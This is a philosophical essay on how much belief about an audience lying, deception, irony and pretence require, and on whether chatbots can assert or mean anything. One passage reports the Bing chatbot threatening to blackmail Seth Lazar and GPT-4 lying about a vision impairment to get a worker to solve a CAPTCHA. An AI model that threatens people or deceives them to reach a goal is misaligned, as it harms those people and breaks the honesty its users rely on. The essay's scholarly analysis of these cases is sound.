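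Thormann proposes "g-beliefs" and "g-desires" for those systems, which don't have to involve a mind. These are states that together produce behaviour that tends to bring about what the system g-desires, if what it g-believes is true. They must also combine flexibly, so that changing one can change the behaviour. A thermostat has both, since it compares the temperature it registers with the temperature someone has set.

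On Thormann's definition, a system strategically deceives someone if

1. its behaviour causes him to believe something false, or keeps him from believing the truth,
2. the system g-believes that the thing is false, and
3. it behaves this way because it g-desires him to believe it and g-believes that the behaviour will make him believe it.

The third condition requires a second-order g-belief. A thermostat cannot meet it, because its g-beliefs are only about temperatures.

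Dung's definition may be more useful to people worried about harm, since false beliefs can hurt people whatever produced them. But evidence that a system deceives in Dung's minimal sense does not by itself show that it has any beliefs about its audience.

### When the hearer expects a lie

A deceiver has to plan differently when his hearer distrusts him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells a joke about two travellers on a train from Moscow. Trofim asks Pavel where he is going, and Pavel says Pinsk. Trofim calls him a liar, complaining that Pavel really is going to Pinsk and said so only to make Trofim think he was going to Minsk.

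Suppose Trofim were less shrewd. Pavel is going to Pinsk and wants to hide it. If he says "Minsk", Trofim will expect a lie and conclude that Pavel is going to Pinsk. So Pavel says "Pinsk", and Trofim concludes that he is going to Minsk. With this double bluff, Pavel has deceived Trofim, but on the traditional definition he has not lied, because he believes what he said.

Pavel might have noticed that Trofim always believes the opposite of what he tells him. A second-order belief would then be enough, namely that Trofim will think of Minsk if he hears "Pinsk". But if Pavel works this out from Trofim's distrust, he has to think about what Trofim will take him to be doing. He expects Trofim to believe that he intends Trofim to believe that he is going to Pinsk, which is a fourth-order belief. Against the shrewder Trofim of the joke, he would need a triple bluff, which adds two more layers:

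| Pavel's plan | Where he is going | What he says | What Trofim should take him to be doing | What Trofim should conclude | Order of belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lie | Minsk | "Pinsk" | Telling the truth | Pinsk | Second |
| Double bluff | Pinsk | "Pinsk" | Lying | Minsk | Fourth |
| Triple bluff | Minsk | "Pinsk" | Double-bluffing | Pinsk | Sixth |

The table gives the minimum that the traditional definition requires for the lie, and for the bluffs it assumes that Pavel foresees Trofim's reasoning. The lie and the triple bluff involve the same destination, word and false belief, so an observer who knew only these facts could not tell how many layers of belief Pavel had used. Some philosophers deny that the triple bluff is a lie, because they think a liar abuses the hearer's trust and Pavel never asks Trofim to trust him.

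### Bullshit

Harry Frankfurt used the word "bullshit" for what people say when they don't care whether it is true. In a passage that Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit* quotes, he writes that a bullshitter tries to deceive us about "his enterprise". He wants us to think he is trying to tell the truth, but he may not intend to deceive us about the facts or about his own beliefs.

Language Log was introducing a 2024 paper of the same name by Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater, who argue that some of Frankfurt's own examples do not fit this description. When Fania Pascal told her friend Wittgenstein that she felt like a dog that had just been run over, she was surely not trying to mislead him about how much she knew about such dogs. Hicks, Humphries and Slater therefore divide bullshit into two kinds. A speaker produces soft bullshit when she is indifferent to the truth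 but does not intend to mislead anyone about what she is doing. Hard bullshit adds that intention, as when a student who has not done the reading tries to sound knowledgeable.

A soft bullshitter can talk without considering the audience, but a hard bullshitter has to think that the audience may believe he is trying to tell the truth. This is a third-order belief if the intention the audience may attribute to him counts as a layer.

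Hicks, Humphries and Slater argue that ChatGPT produces at least soft bullshit. If it has no intentions, it does not intend to convey truths, and if it has some, they think its design directs them towards producing convincing text rather than accurate text. They also suggest, more tentatively, that its function of imitating human speakers may count as an intention to pass for one, which would make it a hard bullshitter. But a stick insect's shape has the function of making it look like a twig, and the insect needs no beliefs about birds. If a function counts as an intention, something can intend to mislead an audience without having any beliefs about that audience.

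### Irony

When a patient's lunch arrives cold and grey, his doctor might say, "They do spoil you here." She does not believe this, and neither would a hospital manager who said it to reassure the patient. The manager hopes the patient will not notice the insincerity, but the doctor expects him to. Both are considering what he might believe about their own beliefs. The doctor's irony therefore requires a third-order belief, that the patient will recognise that she does not believe what she says.

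*Can Adolescents With Williams Syndrome Tell the Difference Between Lies and Jokes?* (Sullivan, Winner and Tager-Flusberg, 2003) used pairs of stories that isolate a simpler version of this difference. In one pair, Frank has not cleaned up his dishes, and his grandfather has seen them. Frank then says something literally false about them. In the lie version, he does not know that his grandfather has seen the dishes, and in the joke version he does. The experimenters read his final remark in a neutral tone both times, so listeners could not rely on his voice.

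Listeners were asked whether Frank knew that his grandfather knew that he had not cleaned up. This is a second-order question, so answering it by understanding Frank's mind takes a third-order belief. Frank needs only a second-order belief about what his grandfather knows. Judging whether a remark is ironic therefore takes a belief one order higher than making the remark does.

In 1991, Ellen Winner and Sue Leekam argued that hearers tell irony from white lies by working out whether the speaker wants the listener to know the truth (Mazzarella and Pouscoulous, 2023, *Ironic speakers, vigilant hearers*). A 1995 study by Sullivan, Winner and Natalie Hopfield put more weight on what the speaker thinks the listener already knows. It found that children had to understand this before they could tell lies from jokes. In most studies of this kind, children understood the relevant mental states about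 two years before they could tell the two apart, so this understanding does not seem to be enough.

The 2003 results support the same conclusion. Sullivan and colleagues tested 39 young people with Williams syndrome, Prader–Willi syndrome or an intellectual disability of unknown cause. Twenty-two answered the second-order question correctly for at least three of the four stories, but only four recognised both jokes. The others tended to call the jokes lies because what Frank said was untrue.

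Later evidence is mixed. In 2008, Eva Filippova and Janet Astington found that performance on a second-order false-belief test predicted how well children aged five, seven and nine understood irony, even after controlling for age, memory, vocabulary and sensitivity to tone of voice. But *Sincere, Deceitful, and Ironic Communicative Acts*, a study of children aged three to eight, found no specific role for second-order theory of mind.

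Children who miss irony may think the speaker is lying or think the speaker is sincere. *The Development of Mandarin-Speaking Children’s Comprehension of Irony* compares two earlier studies. In one, about 72% of children's responses to sarcastic remarks treated the remarks as deceptive. In the other, about 70% of the responses that missed the sarcasm treated the speaker as sincere, and 22% treated the speaker as lying. The two studies asked different questions and scored the answers differently, which may explain part of the difference.

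Even a reliable correlation would not show that hearers think through these layers. Nakassis and Snedeker (2002) argue that we need second-order mental states to describe how irony differs from deception, but that this description does not explain how people understand irony. Adults sometimes interpret ironic remarks as quickly as literal ones. Many metaphors are also literally false, yet understanding them does not correlate with success on second-order tests in the same way that understanding irony does.

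Mazzarella and Pouscoulous attribute the difference to the attitude that irony expresses. To understand an ironic remark, a hearer must realise that the speaker judges some thought false or absurd. They also show that an ironist need not expect her hearer to know the truth already. After a bad meal, someone might say "The food was really succulent!" to the friend who recommended the restaurant and still thinks highly of it. The friend can tell from her face or tone that she is being ironic without agreeing with her about the food. The ironist needs a belief about whether her hearer will recognise her attitude, and the third-order formulation captures this better than one about what the hearer knows of the food.

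Small children may be able to use irony with less understanding of their audience than adults have. According to *Playing with Expectations*, they make remarks at home that we would call ironic if an adult made them, although most experiments find no understanding of irony before five or six. The experiments may be too hard, or a child's funny falsehood may not count as irony if she has no idea how her parents will take it.

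### Pretence

On one theory of irony, the ironist pretends to be someone who would say such a thing sincerely, and expects her hearer to see through the pretence. But much pretence has no audience. A girl alone in her room who pretends that a banana is a phone and chats to her grandmother has to know that it is a banana, but she need not believe anything about what anyone else believes.

If she puts on the call as a show for her parents, she will normally expect them to know that nobody is on the line, which is a second-order belief. An actor who pretends to collapse on stage similarly relies on the audience knowing that he is not ill. If he thought they would call an ambulance, he would have to make the pretence clearer. But not every performer may have such a belief. The stage and the curtain help show the audience that an actor is pretending, and a child playing a shepherd in a school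 nativity play may only have learned where to stand.

Someone who deceives her employer by pretending to be ill to get a day off work needs the opposite belief, that he will not see through the pretence. An actor could combine acting with deception by delivering a line about his short life in a way meant to make the audience think he is really dying. On the traditional definition he is lying, but philosophers who think every lie is an assertion deny this, because he is speaking his part rather than asserting anything.

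### Shame and embarrassment

*Studying Irony Detection Beyond Ironic Criticism* describes a version of the lie-and-joke test in which a witness sees someone secretly break a rule, for example by stealing food. In the joke stories, the culprit knows the witness saw him and makes an ironic remark to hide his shame. His shame seems to depend on a belief about what the witness knows.

Embarrassment often depends on a belief about what someone else has noticed. If a doctor calls her patient by the wrong name, she feels relieved if he seems not to notice and blushes if she sees him wince. If she then learns that he winced from pain and never heard the name, her embarrassment will probably fade, though only her belief about what he noticed has changed.

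People can feel shame without a witness. If the doctor copied out last week's notes instead of examining a patient, she may feel ashamed even though she is certain that nobody will find out. Thinking that she has fallen short of her own standards is enough. She might condemn herself without imagining anyone else's reaction. Even if she does imagine a colleague's contempt, as a defender of the audience requirement could say, that is different from believing that any colleague feels it.

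Even embarrassment may not always require a belief about a belief. A toddler who hides her face while relatives sing to her has noticed that they are looking at her, but she may have no idea what they think.

For each attitude, the table gives the lowest order that suffices on the accounts above and the main reason to doubt it. "None" means the attitude requires no belief about an audience's mind.

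| Attitude | What the person must believe about the audience | Lowest order | Main dissent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying, with intent to deceive | He may believe my false statement | Second | Bald-faced liars do not try to convince anyone |
| Lying, without intent to deceive | None; only that the statement is false | First | Bald-faced "lies" may not be genuine assertions |
| Deceiving | What I do will give him a false belief | Second | Dung requires only that false beliefs serve the deceiver's goals |
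| Double bluff | He will believe the opposite of what I say | Second | Foreseeing why he will do so takes a fourth-order belief |
| Soft bullshit | None | None | Frankfurt says that bullshitters misrepresent what they are up to |
| Hard bullshit | He may think that I am trying to tell the truth | Third | A function may count as an intention without any belief |
| Irony | He will recognise that I do not believe what I say | Third | Small children seem to make ironic remarks |
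| Solitary make-believe | None; only that things are not as I pretend | First | None discussed here |
| Acting for spectators | They know that this is not real | Second | The setting may make the belief unnecessary |
| Embarrassment | Someone has noticed my blunder | Second | Noticing that people are looking may be enough |
| Shame | None; only that I have fallen short | First | Shame may involve an imagined observer |

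## The dispute over whether language models can mean or assert anything

Suppose a patient asks a chatbot whether it is good news that his lymph nodes are "positive", and the chatbot replies that the cancer has spread to them. A doctor who wrote the same reply would be making an assertion. On Grice's account, she would also intend the patient to believe it partly because he recognises that intention. Philosophers disagree about whether the chatbot asserts anything, and some deny that its words mean anything.

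### Tiehen's causal argument

In 2026 Justin Tiehen, in *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts*, argued that the chatbot has asserted nothing, because it cannot have intentions about what anyone believes. He leaves open whether it has intentions of other kinds. His argument runs as follows:

1. Standard language models learn only statistical associations, and nothing can learn what causes what from those alone.
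2. To have theory of mind is to grasp a causal theory about mental states.
3. So language models lack theory of mind, and have no concept of belief or intention.
4. Speech acts, such as asserting and requesting, require intentions about a hearer's mental states.
5. So language models perform no speech acts.

Tiehen takes the first premise from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who distinguishes three levels of claims about the world. Tiehen illustrates the difference with prayers for rain. In church records from Murcia in Spain, covering 1600 to 1836, the probability of rain on a given day was 71% higher if the local church had prayed for it in the previous month. We can ask about this at each level:

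- **Association:** How likely is rain, given that the church has prayed? Pearl writes this as P(rain | prayer), and anyone can work it out from the records.
- **Intervention:** How likely is rain if someone gets the church to pray, whatever the weather has been? Pearl writes this as P(rain | do(prayer)).
- **Counterfactual:** The church prayed and it rained. Would it have rained if the church had not prayed?

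The economists who studied the records think droughts explain the association. In Murcia, a long dry spell makes later rain more likely and also leads people to pray. If the economists are right, P(rain | prayer) is higher than P(rain), but P(rain | do(prayer)) is not; that is, praying does not make rain more likely. Yet records of prayer and rain alone could look the same if prayer did cause rain. Pearl concludes that a learner with only associations to go on must start with some causal assumptions. Programmers could supply these, so he is not arguing against machine intelligence in general. But Tiehen says the familiar language models started without them.

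The second premise comes from the theory-theory, which Tiehen regards as the dominant account of theory of mind. It holds that people understand minds through an informal theory of the causes and effects of mental states. The doctor knows, for instance, that the word "positive" may cause her patient to believe he is well, and that this belief may cause him to skip his next appointment.

Tiehen uses a toy theory to show why a learner needs the concept of a cause. In this theory, bodily damage causes pain, pain causes anxiety, and anxiety causes nail-biting. Someone who had never heard the words "pain" and "anxiety" could learn from the theory that they name two states linking bodily damage to nail-biting. But someone who didn't understand "causes" would learn nothing about either state.

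For the fourth premise, Tiehen uses an analysis of assertion inspired by Strawson, which requires intentions like those Grice described. He would accept a weaker version in which the speaker has an objective instead of an intention, or aims to give the hearer a reason instead of causing a belief. He insists only that the speaker's aim concern mental states.

Tiehen imagines a church in Murcia whose chatbot handles prayer requests. It writes "Please God, make it rain" when people mention a drought, perhaps on exactly the occasions when a human employee would. He accepts that the words have their conventional meaning but denies that the chatbot is praying, because it has no idea that anyone might understand the words and act on them.

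### Test scores and threats

Language models do well on many tests of theory of mind. Tiehen thinks these scores don't mean what they mean in people, and admits that his argument would collapse if they did. Nobody can see a pain or a belief, so people have to infer them as hidden causes of behaviour. But in the sentence "Joanna is crying because she is in pain", the word "pain" is as easy to see as the word "crying". A model can therefore answer the test questions by learning how words for mental states are used with other words, without any view about what those states do.

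Good scores could come from this or from real theory of mind, so Tiehen looks for behaviour that would tell them apart. People use theory of mind in almost every interaction. He argues that we should expect a model that had it to use it just as pervasively to pursue its goals, and not only to answer psychologists' questions. It would threaten people, plead with them, ask unprompted questions or trade useful information for things it wants. A model without arms has little opportunity to use knowledge of physics, but it has constant opportunities to affect people's minds with words.

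Tiehen considers two apparent examples of blackmail and lying by chatbots. In February 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot told the philosopher Seth Lazar that it could blackmail and ruin him, but it did nothing further and had no clear goal. GPT-4 reportedly told a hired worker that it had a vision impairment, so that he would solve a puzzle designed to keep out machines. Tiehen agrees with the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell that popular reports exaggerated how much of this GPT-4 did on its own. He says that regular lying or blackmail in pursuit of a goal would persuade him far more than any test score. Later experiments on deception are therefore directly relevant to his view.

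Tiehen's prediction is less decisive than he suggests, because it depends on a model's goals as well as its understanding. A doctor uses her understanding of patients without threatening them. If developers have trained a chatbot to answer questions helpfully, it might use theory of mind mainly to explain things well, which would be much harder to notice than blackmail. Threats would not be conclusive evidence of theory of mind either, since a model could be imitating the many threats in its training text, so Tiehen is right to ask whether the model follows up on them.

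### Does Pearl's limit apply to chatbots?

Tiehen acknowledges that some researchers are more optimistic about causal reasoning in language models, but he mostly assumes Pearl's view. There are reasons to doubt that this view applies to modern chatbots.

One objection is that models learn from more than bare records of events. Their training text includes reports of experiments, and it may include the economists' explanation of the rain in Murcia. A person can learn from that explanation that prayer doesn't bring rain, without collecting data. A defender of Pearl could answer that the person already understood causation, while a model learns only which words tend to accompany "because". A critic of Tiehen would deny this answer's assumption that learning how people use causal words could never amount to learning about causes.

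Training on feedback poses a more direct problem. Suppose developers have a model answer the patient's question many times. The model picks its words partly at random, so some replies say "positive" and others say "has spread". People then rate the replies. A random draw decides which wording a rater sees, much as in an experiment, whereas in Murcia drought affected when the church prayed. The ratings are therefore evidence about what the wording *causes*, which belongs to Pearl's second level.

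Conversations with users also provide some evidence of this kind. If the patient writes back with relief after reading "positive", the model's context includes both its own words and the patient's reaction to them. Its weights do not change, but its activations could reflect what happened.

None of this shows that a model understands how words affect people, because feedback could give it good habits without teaching it why they work. A rater may prefer a reply because it is kind or detailed, so a high rating doesn't reveal what the rater came to believe. Tiehen himself notes a suggestion by Pearl and Dana Mackenzie that most animals remain at the level of association, even though they constantly act on the world. Feedback gives a chatbot an opportunity to learn about causes, so Pearl's argument no longer shows that it couldn't have learned about them, but it is still an open question whether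 it has.

### Simulation instead of theory

Tiehen also sets aside simulation theory, the main rival to the theory-theory. It holds that people attribute mental states by using their own minds as models of other people's. The doctor might imagine that she had never been to medical school and was told her nodes were positive, notice that she would feel relieved, and expect the same of her patient, without needing a list of what beliefs cause.

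A language model might do something similar, since it can continue a text as various people would. Before replying, it could in effect predict what a worried patient would write after reading each possible reply. If this is a kind of theory of mind, a model could have it without the causal theory that Tiehen thinks it cannot acquire.

But a simulation has to predict accurately what would happen if the speaker chose different words. If the model has learned only that texts tend to describe patients as relieved after the word "positive", its simulation may repeat an accidental association. A simulator also has to attribute the result to the patient and keep it separate from what the simulator itself takes to be true. So simulation theory removes Tiehen's second premise but doesn't guarantee that models meet the remaining requirements.

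### Assertion without thoughts about a hearer

Tiehen defends premise 4 least. He says he assumes it without argument, and he acknowledges that his conclusion would not apply to models under some accounts of speech acts. Expressionists, for example, hold that to assert something is to express a belief. If a speaker can express a belief without having the concept of belief, then a model without theory of mind could still make assertions, provided it had beliefs to express.

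Other philosophers define assertion by its rules. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever list several in *Making AI Intelligible* (2024). One rule is that a speaker must assert only what is true. Others require her to have warrant for what she asserts, to know it, or at least to believe that she knows it. None of these rules involves the hearer's beliefs. Cappelen and Dever suggest that current theories may be too closely tied to humans, and that philosophers could find a notion of assertion that fits machines. They still need to explain what it would take for a machine to follow a rule.

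One experiment shows that models can apply such a rule to someone else. *Assertion and Belief* (2026) compares models' judgements about a speaker called Robin with four hypotheses about what she may say. The best match was the hypothesis that Robin may assert only what she believes. The models accepted that she could assert that a skywalk was not safe if she believed this against her evidence, which a rule requiring justification would forbid. The result was undetermined only for K2 3.7B without reasoning. But a model could apply this rule to Robin without obeying it in its own replies.

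Butlin and Viebahn (2025) argue in *AI assertion* that an asserter must produce outputs whose function is to describe how things are, and that the agents it interacts with must be able to sanction it. They argue that a model trained only to predict text fails the first requirement because its function is to produce likely text. Developers can change this by training the model further to give correct answers, but making it liable to sanction is harder.

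*Chatting with Bots* (Williams and Bayne, 2024) explains that Butlin and Viebahn think a speaker can be sanctioned only if others keep track of its credibility, it is sensitive to their doing so, and losing credibility is bad for it. A chatbot might meet the first two conditions, since users learn how reliable it is and people's assessments of its answers shape it during training. But Butlin and Viebahn see little reason to think that losing credibility is bad for a chatbot, since it would probably have to be conscious or care about something for the loss to be bad for it.

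They support the third condition with the example of a thermometer that cleans and recalibrates itself when enough people press a button to report wrong readings. The thermometer is sensitive to complaints, but it seems odd to say that anyone has punished it or that it makes assertions. The example also shows how far this account is from Grice's. On this account, a chatbot could have excellent beliefs about its audience's beliefs and still fail to assert anything because it had nothing to lose.

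In *On the Discourse Ethics of Large Language Models*, Monti uses Jürgen Habermas's theory of communication to reach a similar conclusion. Chatbots adapt to what users write, but Monti argues that they do not reflect on norms and change their conduct accordingly, as communicative agents must.

### Are the words themselves meaningless?

Tiehen denies that a chatbot can assert that the cancer has spread, and so do Butlin and Viebahn. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) go further in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, denying that the chatbot's sentence "The cancer has spread" has any literal meaning.

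Hattiangadi and Schoubye start from ambiguous sentences. If Sita says "A bat is stuck in the window", her intention seems to settle whether she means an animal or a piece of sports equipment. Suppose she believes it is an animal, but everyone else can see a baseball bat there. Her listeners will take her to mean the baseball bat, yet most people would probably judge that what she said was false. They conclude that her intention fixes the meaning even when her audience interprets her differently.

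They extend this to all words, because a string of letters could mean anything in some possible language. A speaker has to attach her words to the conventions of a particular language, which requires some beliefs about how people will interpret them. In Toronto, Sita can't use "There is something in the boot" to talk about a car's luggage space, because she has no reason to expect Canadians to understand her that way.

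Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that the attitudes can be implicit, so a child can have them without ever having thought about conventions. Sita has one concept for the animal and another for the equipment, and whichever concept explains her use of the word "bat" also determines what she means by it.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny that language models have even implicit attitudes of this kind. Models break text into tokens that need not match words, and developers train them to predict tokens, not to communicate. They also argue that "bat" gets the same list of numbers whatever it means, so nothing in the model could determine which meaning applies.

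That last claim is true only of the list of numbers a token starts with. Self-attention then updates those numbers, so "bat" can end up with different ones in a sentence about caves than in one about cricket. If those differences explain what the model writes next, they resemble the two concepts in Sita's mind. The argument from training is also inconclusive if Goldstein and Levinstein are right that representing the world may help a model predict text.

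Other philosophers think a model's words can get their meanings from the community whose text it was trained on. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen describe Lucy, who reads on an unreliable website that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. In fact, Gödel did. Although Lucy knows nothing else about Peano, she says something false about him when she repeats the claim. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that a model could likewise refer to Peano by using the name as that community does.

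Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that borrowing a name requires an intention. They cite Saul Kripke's point that someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark is no longer using it to refer to the emperor. Mandelkern and Linzen allow that an intention of this kind may be necessary, but they think it would be very undemanding and see no clear argument that models lack it.

If language models' outputs are meaningless, we need to explain why people learn so much from them. Hattiangadi and Schoubye compare the outputs to an ant's trail in the sand that happens to form an English sentence, which a passer-by may read as if a competent speaker had written it. They call the result ersatz meaning, and think readers of chatbots choose whatever interpretation is most likely to teach them something.

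Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, had already developed a similar idea. He argues that a chatbot's outputs are literally meaningless but meaningful within a game of make-believe, in which the user treats the chatbot as a character who speaks. His main example is ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist. Its creator's secretary knew that it was only a program, yet she asked him to leave the room while she talked to it. Her employer thought she was deluded. Mallory replies that privacy would not have been her main concern if she had really believed she was talking to a new form of intelligent life, and he compares her instead to someone who cries at a play.

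People can also use make-believe to learn facts. They may talk of asking a pocket calculator a question and getting an answer, and they can rely on the result because of how the calculator works. Similarly, if the system is reliable, the patient could learn that his cancer has spread by imagining that someone has told him so. On this account, only the patient needs to think about beliefs and intentions.

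Mallory says more advanced systems are simply more convincing characters. Williams and Bayne object that he treats chatbots too much like calculators. They think a chatbot is closer to being a real speaker because it can defend its answer, explain it and withdraw it when someone shows that it is wrong.

### Conversation with something that has no beliefs

Connolly's *Conversations with Chatbots* addresses the same gap between how chatbots work and what they can do. It combines two claims that seem plausible separately. The first is that chatbots are designed to calculate probabilities, so we have no grounds for crediting them with intentions, beliefs or knowledge. The second is that they can hold sophisticated conversations. If both claims are true, theories that explain conversation by people's beliefs about each other's beliefs need to change.

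In June 2023 Connolly told a customised version of the chatbot Claude-Instant that he had been delighted when a film's credits started rolling. It responded as though it understood that he disliked the film. Philosophers call such hints implicatures. On Grice's account, the hearer has to suppose that the speaker disliked the film, and the speaker has to think that the hearer can work this out. If the chatbot has no beliefs, it supposes nothing. Connolly concludes that he therefore hinted at nothing, so people can't use implicature with chatbots. Someone could object that people often hint at things to hearers who miss the hint.

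Connolly considers denying either claim, or lowering the requirements for conversation. As a way to lower them, he points to Mitchell Green and Jan Michel, who replace a speaker's intentions with objectives, which do not seem to require consciousness. He notes that this does not yet explain implicature, because these objectives do not include getting anyone to recognize them.

Connolly's first claim is the weaker one. A chatbot does calculate probabilities, but that doesn't rule out its having beliefs, just as being a network of cells doesn't rule out a brain's having them. Connolly acknowledges in a note that his claim may beg the question against theories on which minds are computational.

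### Something short of assertion

Williams and Bayne try to accommodate both sides by comparing chatbots with toddlers. When someone asks a toddler what she did today and she says "zoo!", it is hard to say whether she has asserted that she went to the zoo. She may understand the word only partly and have little idea of what her listener knows. Williams and Bayne call this proto-assertion, meaning that she has some of the features of an asserter, or has them to a limited degree.

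They think chatbots are also proto-asserters, but with a different mix of features. A chatbot may understand the norms of assertion better than a toddler but be no more open to sanction. It also need not have the complex intentions Grice described. Some sensitivity to what its audience knows and needs may be enough. They think models may have this sensitivity even if their theory of mind is unreliable.

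Green and Michel reject such halfway cases because they doubt that anything can be a promise or an assertion to some degree. The category could also become too broad. The recalibrating thermometer meets two of Butlin and Viebahn's three conditions, so to exclude it Williams and Bayne have to rely on other features, such as defending and explaining what one has said. Tiehen can accept a version of Williams and Bayne's view. He suggests that full assertion may require intentions about a hearer's mind, while proto-assertion requires only the expression of a belief.

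Williams and Bayne reject the idea that chatbots merely speak for someone else. If a father sends his daughter to buy flour, one can say he makes the request through her. But when a general-purpose chatbot tells a patient that his cancer has spread, no particular person has decided to tell him that.

### The case for communicative intentions

Nuhu Osman Attah rejects the sceptics' starting point. He argues that people deny communicative intentions to language models largely because they accept strong Gricean assumptions about what competence in a language requires, and he thinks the evidence has refuted those assumptions. If we drop them and compare the workings of models and humans fairly, he argues, we have no good reason to think that only humans have communicative intentions. By itself, this reply does not show that a given model has any intention when it answers the patient.

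*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) offers more positive evidence. It claims that models sometimes infer partial representations of the beliefs, desires and intentions of a text's likely author, and that these representations then affect what the models write, as a person's intentions affect what she says.

He illustrates this with a toy encyclopedia. Some of its authors believe one set of propositions, some believe another, and the rest believe both sets, including the contradictions between them. Each of 10,000 articles lists ten propositions that its author believes, without identifying the author. Andreas trained a small language model on these articles and had it write new ones. Of the new articles, 31% fitted an author of the first kind, 33% fitted the second, and the rest fitted only an author who believed both sets. A probe of the model's internal state halfway through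 an article identified the kind of author with 98% accuracy. When Andreas started the model in the average state for articles by the first kind of author, 89% of its output matched that kind.

Alec Radford and colleagues had found something similar in real text in 2017. They trained a model on 82 million Amazon product reviews without showing it the star ratings. A single unit in the model predicted whether a review was favourable with 92% accuracy. When they fixed that unit at a high or low value, the model wrote favourable or unfavourable reviews.

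Both these models used an older design than the transformer. Andreas does not conclude that either was an agent with beliefs of its own. He thinks the beliefs belong to the authors a model represents, who change from one text to the next. These authors resemble Mallory's fictional character, but that character exists in the reader's imagination, while Andreas looks for the authors' beliefs inside the model.

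A sceptic could say that Radford's unit represents favourable wording, not an intention to praise. Even if Andreas is right about intentions, these experiments concern what an author believes or feels about a subject, not what she expects a reader to believe. A model that predicts patient leaflets well might represent those expectations too, but the encyclopedia and review experiments do not show that it does.

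Lederman and Mahowald raise a different problem for sceptics. They first defend the idea that models are like photocopiers or libraries, which pass on the meaning of other people's words. A photocopy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* is meaningful although the photocopier intends nothing, and they argue that even a model's new sentences can get their meaning from its training text. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that a copier has to preserve what the original author meant, and that models respond only to statistical patterns that happen to accompany meaning.

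The library view has more trouble explaining new names. Suppose the doctor asks a chatbot to write and title a leaflet about lymph nodes. The chatbot calls it "Nodewell", and later remarks that "Nodewell" is too long for one page. The name seems to refer to this leaflet, but it can't have inherited that reference from the training text, because neither the leaflet nor its name existed then. Lederman and Mahowald call this the novel reference problem. The problem is easy to solve if the model has beliefs, desires and intentions, and an interpretationist may count the fact that these states would explain such behaviour as a reason to think the model has them.

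Mallory could reply that the chatbot names the leaflet only within the user's make-believe, or the doctor might establish the reference herself when she adopts the title. But even if the chatbot intended to name the leaflet, it would not need a belief about an audience to do so. Someone can name her diary without expecting anyone else to learn the name.

### What behavioural tests could change

Tests of a chatbot's behaviour can show whether it is likely to have intentions about a hearer, but not whether assertion requires them, since that is a question about what assertion is. Tiehen says the chatbot in his prayer example would not be praying even if it acted just like a human employee, but he still treats behaviour as evidence about the mechanism behind it. His prediction about pervasive use depends on this.

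| Position | Could a behavioural test change it? |
|---|---|
| Tiehen: models lack theory of mind, so they perform no speech acts | The first half, yes, especially if models often deceived people to reach a goal; his requirement for speech acts, no |
| Hattiangadi and Schoubye: outputs are meaningless | Hardly; evidence from inside a model would matter more |
| Mallory: outputs are meaningful only in make-believe | Hardly, though he allows that future systems might be real speakers |
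| Butlin and Viebahn: assertion requires liability to sanction | Not the requirement, and only indirectly whether a model meets it |
| Connolly: chatbots converse well but have no beliefs | The claim about conversation, yes; the claim about beliefs, not while it rests on their design |
| Williams and Bayne: chatbots are proto-asserters | Yes; sensitivity to an audience could move them closer to full assertion or further away |
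| Attah: there is no good reason to deny models communicative intentions | Partly, if models failed where humans succeed; his case against Grice depends on evidence about humans |
| Andreas: models represent the intentions of likely authors | Yes, together with evidence from inside the model |
| Lederman and Mahowald: new names are easy to explain if models have intentions | Yes; a model that lost track of what its own names referred to would weaken the explanation |

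Butlin and Viebahn's requirement is especially difficult to test. If a chatbot worked hard to keep a user's trust, for example by volunteering corrections that made it look worse in the short run, that would be some evidence that it cared about its credibility. But developers could train a chatbot to do this without its caring about anything, much as an engineer could build a thermometer that recalibrates itself after complaints.

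## What behaviour would show a belief about the audience

Behaviour is evidence that a language model has beliefs about its readers only if a model without such beliefs would be less likely to behave that way. Researchers who study animals faced the same problem earlier, because a chimpanzee can react to what others do without thinking about what they know.

### From puppet shows to snakes

In *Does the chimpanzee have a theory of mind?*, Premack and Woodruff (1978) had a chimpanzee watch people struggling with problems, such as a door that would not open. She then chose between pictures, one of which showed a solution, such as a key, and did reasonably well. But a later review, *Social cognition and metacognition in great apes*, points out that she was a single, language-trained ape and may just have associated doors with keys.

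According to The Open University's teaching material, Dennett and several other philosophers worried instead that the chimpanzee may have solved the problem herself and picked the picture that matched her own solution. If so, she did not need to think about what the person in the picture wanted.

In his comment on the experiment, Dennett took puppet shows as a model for a better kind of test. Moll, Khalulyan and Moffett (2016) recount his example in *2.5-Year-Olds Express Suspense When Others Approach Reality With False Expectations*. Punch throws a box around to punish Judy, who he thinks is inside. The children have seen her slip out, and they squeal with delight at what is coming. Knowing that the box is empty would not by itself make the scene funny, so they seem to realise that Punch doesn't know it. Dennett's idea inspired the false-belief tests, although he had hoped for something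 more natural than questioning children.

Moll and her colleagues filmed children aged two and a half watching a puppet return to a box whose contents another puppet had spoiled, and coded signs of tension such as lip-biting. In the first experiment, one group of children showed tension in 53% of the trials in which the puppet had a false belief about the contents, and in 9% of those in which she had no idea what was in the box. But a second group showed about as much tension when the puppet had watched the damage happen (28%) as when she had not (31%). Moll and her colleagues suspected that the children felt sorry for the victim of a malicious act, whatever she knew. When they repeated the experiment with accidental damage, children showed tension in 6% of trials when the puppet had watched it happen and 44% when she had not.

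Wild chimpanzees provide a case closer to a speaker choosing what to tell an audience. In *Wild chimpanzees inform ignorant group members of danger* (2012), Crockford, Wittig and colleagues placed model vipers on paths in Uganda's Budongo Forest and watched how 33 chimpanzees reacted. According to the Max Planck Society's *I know something you don’t know* (2011), real vipers are well camouflaged and can stay in one place for weeks, so a chimpanzee that finds one can help others by alerting them to it.

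The chimpanzees were significantly more likely to give alarm calls if their companions had not seen the snake or had not been there to hear earlier calls. The caller's own arousal and the risk to it or its companions affected how fast it called, but did not significantly explain whether it called. Vergano (2011) reports in *Chimps warn their unaware friends of dangers* that the chimpanzees almost never called to companions that had also seen the snake. They were about twice as likely to warn ignorant companions repeatedly as to warn those that had heard earlier calls.

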